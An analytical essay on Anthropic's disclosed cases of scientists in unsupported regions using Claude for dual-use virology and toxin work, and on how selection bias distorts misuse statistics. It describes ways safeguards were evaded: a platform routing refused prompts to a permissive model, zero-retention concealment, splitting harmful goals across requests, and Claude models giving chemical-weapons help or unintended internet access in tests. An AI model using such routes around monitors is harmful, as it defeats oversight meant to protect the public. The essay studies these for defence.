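The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Its developers disguised the origin of its traffic and built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model. Leong attributes the switch to the other model to the scientist, but Anthropic says the platform's developers set it up, so it is weak evidence of how determined any one scientist was. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. It does not name the Claude model involved or know what the institute wanted the results for. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*,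 points out that Anthropic also does not say whether the other company's model answered.

The second case involved highly pathogenic avian influenza. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the airways. The research plan involved a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, but it was at a very early stage and its purpose is unknown. Labels in the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus. The researcher worked at a credible institution but hid their location and used an anonymous email address. Claude helped to plan studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments and edit the write-up. The researcher did all of this with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models.

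In the third case, one customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The application described high-containment facilities at a state-associated laboratory. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The project aimed to find genes that disable an immune defence and to show that deleting one of them weakens the virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that defence. Gounder describes the aim as altering the viruses to evade immunity better, which is the opposite of what the application proposed. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account, and Anthropic does not identify this customer or say whether anyone submitted the application.

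The last two cases concern toxins, which are poisons made by living things and don't spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and software that generated optimised versions of them. The stated goal was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. Anthropic was concerned because the work was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international compliance assessments had already raised worries about this class of toxins. The other researcher used Claude to redesign a variety of toxins by computer for a national research programme, again largely in a medical context, and told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic does not name the model or estimate uplift in either case, and its account does not show whether anyone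 made the molecules.

| Case | Hostile intent | Interest in using AI | Uplift | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Unknown | Strong | Unknown, with some editing help later | Classifier blocked the application, but the operator returned within days of a ban |
| Avian influenza | Unknown | Strong | Limited, in Anthropic's estimate | Work took place only on weak models |
| Orthopoxviruses | Unknown | Clear | A full draft in an hour, with unknown effect on the research | Classifier allowed it |
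| Venom atlas | Unknown | Clear | No estimate | Classifier allowed most of it |
| Toxin redesign | Unknown | Clear | No estimate | Classifier allowed most of it |

### What the interest in AI implies

The users lived in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, and they went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, using resellers, disguised connections or new accounts. At least one business found it worthwhile to build a platform for virologists and to rebuild its access after a ban. None of this required hostile intent, since scientists in those regions want a good research assistant for the same reasons as scientists anywhere else.

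In the formula for expected harm, such interest is weak evidence of how many groups want a weapon, but stronger evidence of whether a hostile state team would use the uplift available to it. These scientists had some of the skills and facilities that a weapons programme would need, and they used Claude despite working in countries that Anthropic treats as adversarial or at least does not serve. Their use weakens any assumption that a hostile team would avoid American models for fear that the company was watching. A developer that gave such teams only a small chance of using a model like Claude should therefore raise that estimate.

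The inference is weaker for a secret programme than for ordinary laboratories. A careful programme might forbid its staff from using foreign models, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, and Anthropic would not see either choice.

### Uplift in the cases

Anthropic estimates uplift only for the avian influenza case, where it judges that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It bases this judgment on a detailed reading of the exchanges and finds it consistent with what it already knew about Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which can do expert-level biology research. Because that knowledge comes largely from earlier evaluations, a developer that had already lowered its estimate in response to them should not lower it again by the same amount for this case.

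"Clerical" may also understate help with choosing experiments. A researcher who sends thousands of messages over several weeks presumably finds the answers useful, though they may only have saved time. Anthropic's conclusion that the uplift was limited is plausible for models this weak, but it should not be applied to Opus 5.

The orthopoxvirus case is more relevant to current models. Writing a grant application commonly takes weeks, so finishing one in an hour saves a lot of time on that task, but the saving may be small relative to the whole project. If the application would have taken one month and the research three years, cutting the month to an hour would shorten the total by less than 3%.

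The hypothesis matters more than the time saved. If Claude proposed a promising idea that the customer would not have had, it substituted for some scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 now concerns. Writing up the customer's own idea well would not have done so. Anthropic says that Claude drafted the application "end to end", including the central hypothesis, but reports no expert judgement of how good or original the hypothesis was. A developer with access to the transcript could ask several virologists to assess the hypothesis without telling them where it came from. Their assessments would be better evidence about uplift than anything in the published account.

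### Which safeguards worked

The classifier blocked the main request only in the chikungunya case. It let Claude draft the orthopoxvirus application and largely did not impede the two toxin projects. In those cases, Anthropic acted against the accounts after Claude had helped. Many headlines nonetheless said that Anthropic had "blocked" misuse, and Gounder refers to five blocked chats.

Regional restrictions failed at first in all five cases. Bans ended some access, but the operator of the chikungunya platform soon returned with new identities, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies. The classifier worked well on the work that most resembled known pandemic threats but did little about the rest. Anthropic says it intended this in the toxin cases, because it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to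 stop experts from designing new molecules.

Anthropic also credits its classifiers with forcing the avian influenza researcher onto weaker models. The classifiers probably contributed, but Anthropic's account includes no attempt by this researcher to use a stronger model. Price or habit could also explain why the researcher stayed with Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it and then moved to Haiku 4.5. Leong reports a deliberate restriction to older models, which Anthropic's account does not include.

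Two details from the chikungunya case count against the safeguards. First, Claude wrote much of the code for the platform's fallback, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals. A classifier for dangerous biology would not be expected to block ordinary software work, but this software helped scientists get around the classifier. Second, Claude edited later material from the same project after the classifier had blocked the grant application, so the classifier stopped some requests but not all help to the project.

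A single value of s, the share of assistance that safeguards let through, would therefore make the risk estimate misleading. The value may be low for requests about known pathogens with pandemic potential and close to 1 for the computer-aided design of toxins. Averaging the two would overstate the danger from the pathogens and understate the danger from the toxins.

### How much each signal should count

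Since none of the researchers stated a hostile purpose, any judgement about their intent depends on indirect signals. The following ranking, from strongest to weakest as evidence of hostile intent, reflects how easily an innocent researcher could produce each one:

| Signal | Where it appeared | Innocent explanations | Weight as evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | None of the five | Fiction, jokes, testing of safeguards | Strong if credible |
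| Vagueness about agents | Toxin redesign, and perhaps the wording in the chikungunya project | Rivalry, confidentiality rules, defensive secrecy | Moderate |
| Institutional affiliation | Military in one case, state links in three others | Disease defence, ordinary public funding | Moderate if military, weak if merely state-funded |
| Persistence after refusal | Chikungunya platform | Deadlines, commercial motives | Weak to moderate |
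| Concealment of location or identity | All five | The only way to get access | Weak |
| Access to a laboratory | Avian influenza and orthopoxviruses, at least | Normal for a virologist | Very weak |
| Stage of work | Early for influenza, further along for chikungunya | Every project has stages | Almost none |

The last two rows matter for other parts of the estimate. A group that has samples, trained staff and a high-containment laboratory has already overcome obstacles that would stop most people, so it is more likely to succeed whatever its purpose. A project's stage affects how soon harm could follow and how much help the project has yet to receive. A developer might reasonably investigate a well-equipped group first because a mistake about it would do more harm, even if the developer doesn't think the group is more likely to be hostile.

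Anthropic relied most on military affiliation in the chikungunya case. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that such a link does not automatically mean an offensive programme, because the US military also studies diseases that threaten its troops. He added that the pathogens in the cases are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. This second point applies better to chikungunya and avian influenza than to the toxin projects. The affiliation should count for more in a country with an active weapons programme, where a military virology institute is a likely place for part of that work, but Anthropic has not named the countries.

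The significance of concealment also depends on what people hid and from whom. In the toxin redesign case, the researcher wanted vague descriptions in progress reports, but had told Claude enough for Anthropic to recognise a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. Someone trying to hide a weapons programme from an American company would probably not discuss the agents with its chatbot. The vagueness is better evidence that the researcher wanted to keep something from the readers of the progress reports, which could equally be a weapons purpose or an unpublished result.

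In *Anthropic Park*, the virologist Wain-Hobson takes the return of the chikungunya platform after the bans as a sign of a "hidden agenda", and thinks such research has no purpose today except to threaten or do harm. But the platform's operator was the party that returned, and a reseller with customers to serve would have reason to come back even if all of them were working on vaccines. Persistence would be stronger evidence of harmful intent if one scientist had repeatedly rewritten the same refused request, especially if an easier and safer route to the stated medical goal was available.

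Several of these signals also tend to occur together because they share an innocent cause. In a country where Claude is unavailable and the state pays for most science, an ordinary virologist who wants to use it will hide their location, have state funding and probably come back after a ban. An analyst who counted these as three independent warning signs would greatly overstate the case against that person.

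Koblentz would want to see a researcher's publication record and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Most of this information is not in a developer's logs. It could also either raise or lower the estimate of hostile intent. A long record of open vaccine research could lower it, for example, whereas a developer who reads only suspicious exchanges will mostly find reasons to raise it.

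### Does open malice mark an unsophisticated actor?

Anthropic argues that a user who openly states a harmful purpose is often not very sophisticated, because capable actors know that developers are watching. Capable actors can present their work as medicine, because the same experiments have peaceful uses. Their researchers may not know the real purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

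Evidence from criminal cases supports the first part of the argument. In *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026), the cybersecurity expert and attorney Ilia Kolochenko says that suspects often ask chatbots very direct questions because they think nobody else will see them. The article covers investigations of murder and arson rather than chemical or biological weapons. Police solved these cases, so the sample may overrepresent careless people.

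Hiding a harmful purpose takes little skill, so it does not show that a user is skilled. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which a man alleges that his wife planned to poison him with ChatGPT's help. According to the complaint, she asked about a poisonous plant while claiming to fear that he would use it on her. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, so the allegation remains unproven. If it is true, someone with no scientific training in poisons thought of a workable cover story. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that OpenAI found users could get ChatGPT to break its refusal rules in long conversations.

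Suppose that 100 hostile users include 95 novices and five experts, and that 60% of the novices but only 5% of the experts state their purpose openly. More than 99% of those who state it openly are novices, as we would expect from Anthropic's argument. The users who hide their purpose are 38 novices and about five experts, so 11% of them are experts. That is about twice the 5% share among all hostile users, but a user who hides their purpose is still far more likely to be a novice.

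That calculation covers only people already known to be hostile. Among all users, the overwhelming majority of those who give a plausible medical purpose will be telling the truth. If an open threat is evidence of hostility, the absence of one must be at least slight evidence of innocence. If a developer treated both threats and good explanations as suspicious, no evidence could count against its suspicion.

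Unwitting participants are a harder problem, because their conversations would not reveal a purpose they do not know. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, for example, describes an OpenAI report of 8 October 2026 on a covert influence operation whose Latin American staff apparently believed they were doing honest research. OpenAI could see the deception because the operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports. Similarly, a developer would be more likely to discover a disguised weapons programme from its managers' conversations than from its bench scientists'.

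### The 30-day sweep and its coverage

In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. It called most of them "ordinary civilian science" and said that some had notable dual-use potential.

Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, instead wrote that Anthropic had identified about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity". The mistake is understandable because, in the sentence just before the one about the sweep, Anthropic describes its five cases as examples of the range of potentially concerning activity on its platform. But if "most" means more than half, at most 17 of the 35 efforts had notable dual-use potential, and the number could be as low as two or three. Gounder reports the finding accurately and notes that Anthropic does not say how many efforts had that potential.

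The difference would affect any risk estimate based on the number. Someone who relied on Scripps News might multiply 35 by 12 and get 420 concerning projects a year. That total would include the civilian work and count a project that lasted all year 12 times. Even the correct number of dual-use projects would not measure misuse attempts, since most dual-use research has nothing to do with weapons. The sweep supports a narrower conclusion, that scientists at these institutions use Claude for a variety of research and that the groups in the five published cases are not the only ones doing so.

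Coverage of the five cases contains similar mistakes. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, asserts a purpose that Anthropic says it cannot determine. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* applies a passage about evaluations to the cases. Anthropic wrote that evaluations give evidence of capability but cannot show that anyone would use that capability to develop weapons, and it offered the cases to partly fill that gap. CBS readers would think the cases are evidence of capability, which is one of the things they show least clearly. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI* is more careful and makes clear that Anthropic does not accuse the researchers of intending harm.

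### Readings by outside experts

Two former US officials reviewed the report before its release and drew strong conclusions from it. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the findings as real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

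Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, although he finds gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning. Part of Weber's confidence seems to come from knowledge about states rather than from the cases, since he says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Someone who starts from that view will think a military virology project is much more likely to be hostile than someone would who starts from how common ordinary disease research is.

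Koblentz told Gounder that nobody can determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He said that evading access controls could reflect secrecy about a programme, but could also reflect scientists seeking the best tools for their careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who asked Gounder for anonymity likewise found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks. On the published evidence, this is the better reading. Weber could still be right about one or more of the projects, but confirming that would require information the public does not have.

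Anthropic's interests also affect how much weight its account deserves. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company was planning a public share offering and published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs) quotes a critic on X who complained that outsiders cannot verify the company's claims. A company in this position has reasons to appear vigilant and to describe its models as powerful. But it had little reason to invent embarrassing details, such as Claude's help in writing the fallback or the unblocked grant application, so these are more credible than its favourable judgement about why the influenza researcher used weak models.

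### Other developers and criminal cases

The nearest equivalent for OpenAI came from the Wall Street Journal, not the company. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the newspaper's July 2026 finding that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said that most queries concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers dangerously accurate, and people familiar with the matter said that the instructions suited someone with a high school education.

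These exchanges are in some ways the reverse of Anthropic's cases. The users asked directly, many apparently had little training, and the model often answered, so the exchanges are mainly evidence about CB-1 and a failure of safeguards. Anthropic's five cases involve trained scientists and are closer to CB-2. Neither set shows how many people intended an attack.

The uplift in these cases is also uncertain, because it depends on more than the accuracy of the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or make existing information easier to find. Making information easier to find and follow can itself be uplift for a beginner. But nobody has reported what these users could have learned from a search engine, or whether any of them tried to carry out the instructions.

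Even the rate of such queries is unclear. Pearl's account places the hundreds of users in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's covers the period since that summer. Assuming "hundreds" means 300, the rate would be 1,200 users a year if they all appeared within three months, but about 300 a year if they appeared over a full year.

OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. According to Pearl, OpenAI told the Journal that it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. This suggests that it did not consider these queries credible threats, which would be some evidence against hostile intent. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully OpenAI investigated and whether it applied a reasonable standard. Without that information, the lack of referrals should change the estimate only a little.

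The cases that have attracted attention in OpenAI's threat reports concern misuse outside chemistry and biology. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes scams and influence operations in the February edition, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write and manage political content on social media. CNA's account of the October report also concerns influence operations. Google published a threat tracker in 2026 on attempts to copy its models' capabilities but does not appear to have published a biological or chemical case comparable to Anthropic's. Herald Business reports the Journal's finding that Gemini and Claude are vulnerable to similar questions, which is evidence about safeguards and not about who has tried to exploit them.

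Court records could in principle establish intent better than any of these disclosures, because investigators can combine a person's chat history with their purchases, messages and movements. So far the public record contains very little such evidence. Apart from the disputed domestic poisoning case, the most relevant prosecution concerns an alleged ricin plot in India. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that investigators accuse a doctor of working with Islamic State handlers and turning his home into a secret laboratory. Its account of the charges mentions no chatbot, but Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* reports that analysis of the digital evidence was continuing, so AI use could still come to light.

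The lack of a known prosecution is weak evidence that chatbots play no part in such plots. The United States has only about 0.3 public ricin incidents a year, so three years would bring 0.9 on average, with a 41% chance of none. A court case showing that a chatbot helped would be rarer still, because the suspect would have to use one, investigators find the conversation, and prosecutors make it public.

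### How little of the evidence is chemical

Almost none of this evidence concerns chemical weapons. Chemical misuse is not among the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's September report. The two toxin cases come closest, since toxins are on the border between chemical and biological weapons. Ricin, for example, comes from a plant but is a scheduled chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But both researchers were designing molecules on a computer, in projects with largely medical aims, and neither case provides evidence about making or spreading an industrial poison or a nerve agent.

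Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when Anthropic tested them in certain computer-use settings. This evidence about safeguards is a reason to raise s for chemical requests. It provides no information about real users, because Anthropic set up the situations itself.

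Many of the poison queries to ChatGPT may involve chemicals, but the published accounts do not separate them by substance or by the number of people the user might have wanted to harm. Poisoning one person and making a weapon of mass destruction require very different quantities and skills, so a developer could not use the total number of poison queries to estimate how many people had sought a weapon covered by CB-1.

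The published cases give almost no basis for lowering the chemical part of a CB risk estimate. They are overwhelmingly biological, whereas chemical attacks outnumber biological ones by about 11 to 1 in the Global Terrorism Database. Differences in what developers look for and choose to publish, such as the early classifiers' focus on biology, could explain much of this imbalance, so the small number of chemical cases does not show that people who want chemical weapons are not using AI.

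## How samples mislead and how to correct them

The shortage of chemical cases may be an example of selection bias, which is error that arises when the cases a developer sees differ systematically from those it does not see. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't remove this bias, because monitors that miss careful actors will still miss them after ten years of logs. But a developer can work out whether each bias raises or lowers the estimate and look for a measurement that the bias does not affect.

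### Actors the developer does not see

Monitors catch careless people more easily than careful ones, so counts of detected misuse attempts are too low and make hostile actors look less skilled than they are. Careful actors can pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research, as Anthropic noted when it changed Fable 5's biology safeguards. They can also divide the work. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the user splits a harmful goal into several requests, typically seven, none of which achieves it alone. In a harder set, the user also mixes in harmless requests.

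Suppose there are ten careless hostile groups and ten careful ones, and monitors notice 80% of the careless groups and 10% of the careful ones. The developer finds nine groups, eight of them careless. If it took this sample at face value, it would underestimate both the number of hostile groups and their chance of success.

Blocking creates a different gap, because someone whose first question is blocked may leave before revealing a purpose, and the developer never learns whether the question was a misuse attempt. A better classifier can widen this gap by stopping people earlier. The users who stay and try again are unusually persistent, so the attempts a developer can study at length make hostile users seem more persistent than they typically are.

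The platform behind the chikungunya case avoided even the first block. Its developers tested new versions with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and Anthropic found that a version failed if it sent those prompts to Claude instead of a more permissive model. If the platform routed prompts as intended, Anthropic would see only the acceptable requests, and the platform's customers would look harmless.

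Some traffic leaves nothing to review later. The same platform hid its content by using a service with zero data retention, meaning that nobody stores the conversations, and the partners its customers used after the bans had similar arrangements. People can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, in which case the developer never receives the traffic at all. In the Poisson model of detection, d is zero for these users, so a year without sightings should not change the estimate of how many of them attempt misuse. The bias is downward, and the developer cannot measure its size from its own logs.

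Searches outside a developer's own systems have the same weakness. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* describes vendors who search private online spaces for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject. The vendors had found none, but the company wrote that it was "hard to say" whether none existed or the vendors had failed to get into the right places.

### Where developers look and what they publish

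Searches aimed at certain countries find cases there. Anthropic's 30-day sweep covered activity linked to adversarial state institutions, so it could not have found a dangerous project at a university in a friendly country. Suppose two countries each have 20 such projects, and investigators examine 80% of the relevant accounts in one country and 5% in the other. They will find about 16 projects in the first country and one in the second. If they use those results to plan the next search, they will focus on the first country again, and the new results will seem to confirm that it has more projects.

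Access rules can have the same effect. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing identical work in a supported country would not have broken those rules, so Anthropic would have had one less reason to investigate. The five published cases therefore overstate how concentrated this kind of research is in unsupported regions. Counting users by internet address would introduce a different error, because several of these users connected through servers in the United States.

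Developers also publish their most striking cases. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Readers who treat them as typical will overestimate how serious the average case is. Press accounts that describe the work as weapons development, such as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, add to the error.

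The most alarming published case can also get worse over time even if misuse does not. If the seriousness of cases follows a bell curve, the worst of 100 cases will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the worst of 1,000 will be about 3.2. A developer that investigates ten times as many cases will therefore have a more alarming one to publish, even if the mix of cases stays the same.

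People who test safeguards inflate the count of apparent misuse attempts because they send the same requests as attackers. In Anthropic's review of contractor traffic, its own teams and red-teamers accounted for about 95% of the flagged transcripts. Registered testers are fairly easy to separate. Those in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which averaged more than 100 active participants a month, used special accounts and worked on only eight harmful biology questions. Students and hobbyists who test the model without registering are harder to distinguish from real attackers, and if a developer discards everything that resembles a test, attackers can easily escape notice by posing as testers.

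The number of accounts can overstate or understate the number of users. The reseller account in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Treating the account as one user makes the total too low. It also mixes one customer's suspicious requests with the others' ordinary ones, so the account may look safer than that customer would alone.

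Pools of fake accounts can lead analysts to overcount. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. An analyst who treated each account as a separate offender would have counted one company as thousands. Counting the customers instead would have overestimated how many people were choosing to use Claude, because they thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

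### Why trends are fragile

Bias cancels out in a comparison over time only if it stays constant. If a developer always detected a tenth of misuse attempts, a doubling of detections would mean that attempts had doubled. But developers keep changing their models, classifiers and policies, often because of the misuse they are trying to measure, so the share of attempts they detect can change too.

Suppose a developer detects 100 attempts one year and 240 the next. Over the same period, its users have increased by 50%, a new classifier catches 50% of attempts instead of 40%, and a broader policy counts 28% more cases as misuse attempts. These changes explain the whole rise, since 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.28 is 2.4. The average user is no more likely to attempt misuse than before. Total attempts have risen by 50%, far less than the 140% rise in detections.

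Detections can fall for similar reasons. By February 2026, Anthropic had given offline monitoring a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. A drop in cases found that way would not necessarily have meant that people were making fewer attempts. Anthropic had also allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its blocking classifiers. Moving researchers to exempt accounts reduces the number of blocks even if their questions stay the same.

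Counting events by the date they were discovered can create a false trend. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts. A chart by date of discovery would show a surge at the time of that review. Dating each event by when it happened would avoid this, but the chart would show too few events in the most recent months until someone had searched them as thoroughly.

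### The study of 832 banned accounts

A study of cyber misuse shows how hard it is to interpret even a large change. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

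Chance does not plausibly explain the observed difference of 23 percentage points between the two halves. If they contained similar numbers of accounts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points.

Selection could explain why the share of higher-risk accounts rose from 33% to 56%. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, and Guru and colleagues chose them because they had enough detail to identify the techniques. The share would rise this much, with no change among attackers, if a higher-risk account's chance of being in the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, became about two and a half times what it was before. This could happen if detection of serious intrusions improved or investigators spent more time documenting them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

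The scoring may also have changed. The scores draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so an updated classifier could score the same behaviour differently. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding only 6 points to every account's score would raise the share from 33% to 56%.

Some evidence does point to a real change. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had just begun recording more about each account. Risk scores were also similar for people using the chat interface, the programming interface and coding tools, so a shift between products probably doesn't explain the rise. Users asked more often for help with tasks that come after a break-in, such as finding accounts on a victim's network (up 8.9%) and extracting data automatically (up 6.2%). They asked less often for help developing tools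 such as malware (down 12%). These shifts are in the direction Guru and colleagues describe, but are small compared with the jump in risk ratings.

The study is therefore moderate evidence that the cyber misuse Anthropic catches and documents became more serious. It does not establish the article's broader claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the share of higher-risk accounts can rise while their number falls. For example, if higher-risk accounts went from 200 out of 600 to 140 out of 250, their number would fall by 30% but their share would rise from 33% to 56%. The study provides no direct evidence about chemical or biological misuse.

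The next year's figures will be even harder to compare, because Anthropic used the results to expand its classifiers to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores. A later sample will therefore probably contain more high-risk accounts even if attackers do not change.

### Deterrence or displacement

When the number of misuse attempts on a guarded model falls, some people may have given up. Others may have moved to a less guarded model, which is known as displacement. The developer's logs can look the same in both cases, although the effects on total risk are very different.

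Suppose ten groups a year seek a model's help with a weapon, and unrestricted use of the model would raise each group's chance of success by 4 percentage points. Safeguards let through 30% of this help, so the model adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.04, or 0.12, expected weapons a year. The developer then strengthens the safeguards so that they let through only 10%, and attempts to misuse the model fall from ten to four a year.

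| What the other six groups do | Added by the guarded model | Added by other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI for this purpose | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Move to an unguarded model that adds 1 point | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.076 |
| Move to an unguarded model that adds 2 points | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.136 |

The developer's contribution falls by 87% in every row. The total that AI adds falls by the same amount if the six groups stop using AI, but it rises by 13% if they move to an unguarded model that is half as capable. The total stays the same if the alternative model adds about 1.7 points. Pushing groups to a much weaker model can therefore still reduce risk, which is why it matters that the avian influenza researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, whatever the reason. Groups that stop using AI, as in the first row, may still pursue the weapon without it.

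Anthropic's September report gives an example from outside biology. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable and eventually gave up. Anthropic also found that Zhipu had targeted the top model of another American developer and was using the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade that model's answers. Judging by Fable's logs alone, its safeguards would seem to have deterred the company.

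The alternatives may also become more capable. Anthropic reports that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even when those answers contain little biology, and that it lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing such copying, so independent confirmation would be useful. If the finding holds, displaced users will have better alternatives, so a fall in attempts on the guarded model should be less reassuring.

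A developer's logs can help distinguish the two explanations. If an account's dangerous requests disappear while its ordinary work continues, the user may well be sending those requests elsewhere, as the chikungunya platform did. A developer could also strengthen safeguards on one of its models first and watch for a rise in suspicious requests on the others. This would catch only users who stay with the same developer, since someone who moves to a downloaded model looks the same in the logs as someone who has given up.

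### Making counts comparable

The simplest remedy is to keep the definition and the denominator fixed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this by estimating the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. That share correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, so relying on reports would give a different picture. An AI developer could similarly publish misuse attempts per million users or per million biology conversations. It would also need to report the total number of attempts, because chemical and biological risk depends on that total.

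It also helps to count each source of detection separately. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* recorded 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. If a company introduced such a classifier partway through a series, the total might jump by about 15%, but readers could still compare the number of matched files with earlier periods. However, a fixed definition becomes outdated. If attackers turn to something it does not cover, the series will stay flat while the danger grows.

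Running the same classifier on old and new traffic removes the effect of a classifier change. In the earlier example, detections rose from 100 to 240. If the developer applied the new classifier and policy to the previous year's traffic, it would find 160 cases. The rise from 160 to 240 is the true 50% increase in attempts. Dividing by the number of users would then show that attempts per user had not changed.

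Rerunning a new classifier on old conversations works only if those conversations still exist. A developer that deletes them after 30 days can instead run both the old and new classifiers on new traffic for a month and use the ratio between their results to adjust the earlier figures. Neither approach recovers what people would have written if an earlier safeguard had not stopped them. A recent classifier may also recognise this year's ways of disguising misuse better than last year's.

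A classifier that gives consistent results can still make systematic errors. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police incident logs, a language model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of logs. After people reviewed a sample and the researchers corrected for the errors, the estimate fell to 5.0%.

The standard correction, which Pinterest uses when errors become large enough to matter, is:

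true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the classifier's false-positive rate and r is its sensitivity. If f is 0.1%, r is 90% and the classifier flags 0.19% of items, the true rate is about 0.1%, roughly half the measured one. Because errors inflate the figures for rare violations, Dobi and colleagues treat any unusual rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked those that most affect the estimate.

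The correction fails when misuse is extremely rare. Suppose ten users in a million are malicious, and a developer measures f by testing its classifier on 100,000 harmless users. The uncertainty in f is then around 200 users per million, 20 times the rate of malicious users the developer is trying to estimate.

Using several expert reviewers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Pinterest checks its automated labels against the majority view of three human reviewers. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But reviewers who lack the same piece of information will make the same mistake. Repeated queries to language models can also produce shared errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) treats errors as plausibly dependent across models and prompts, so agreement among the answers may only narrow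 the range of possible rates instead of fixing a single value.

The review should also be blind at first, because reviewers who know that an account comes from an adversarial country may read its requests more suspiciously. They could judge the scientific content without knowing the user's country, the date or the classifier's score, then judge again after learning the user's affiliation. Recording both judgements would keep affiliation as evidence and show how much it influenced the result. Adding harmless conversations on similar topics would show how often reviewers wrongly see danger.

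### Planting test cases

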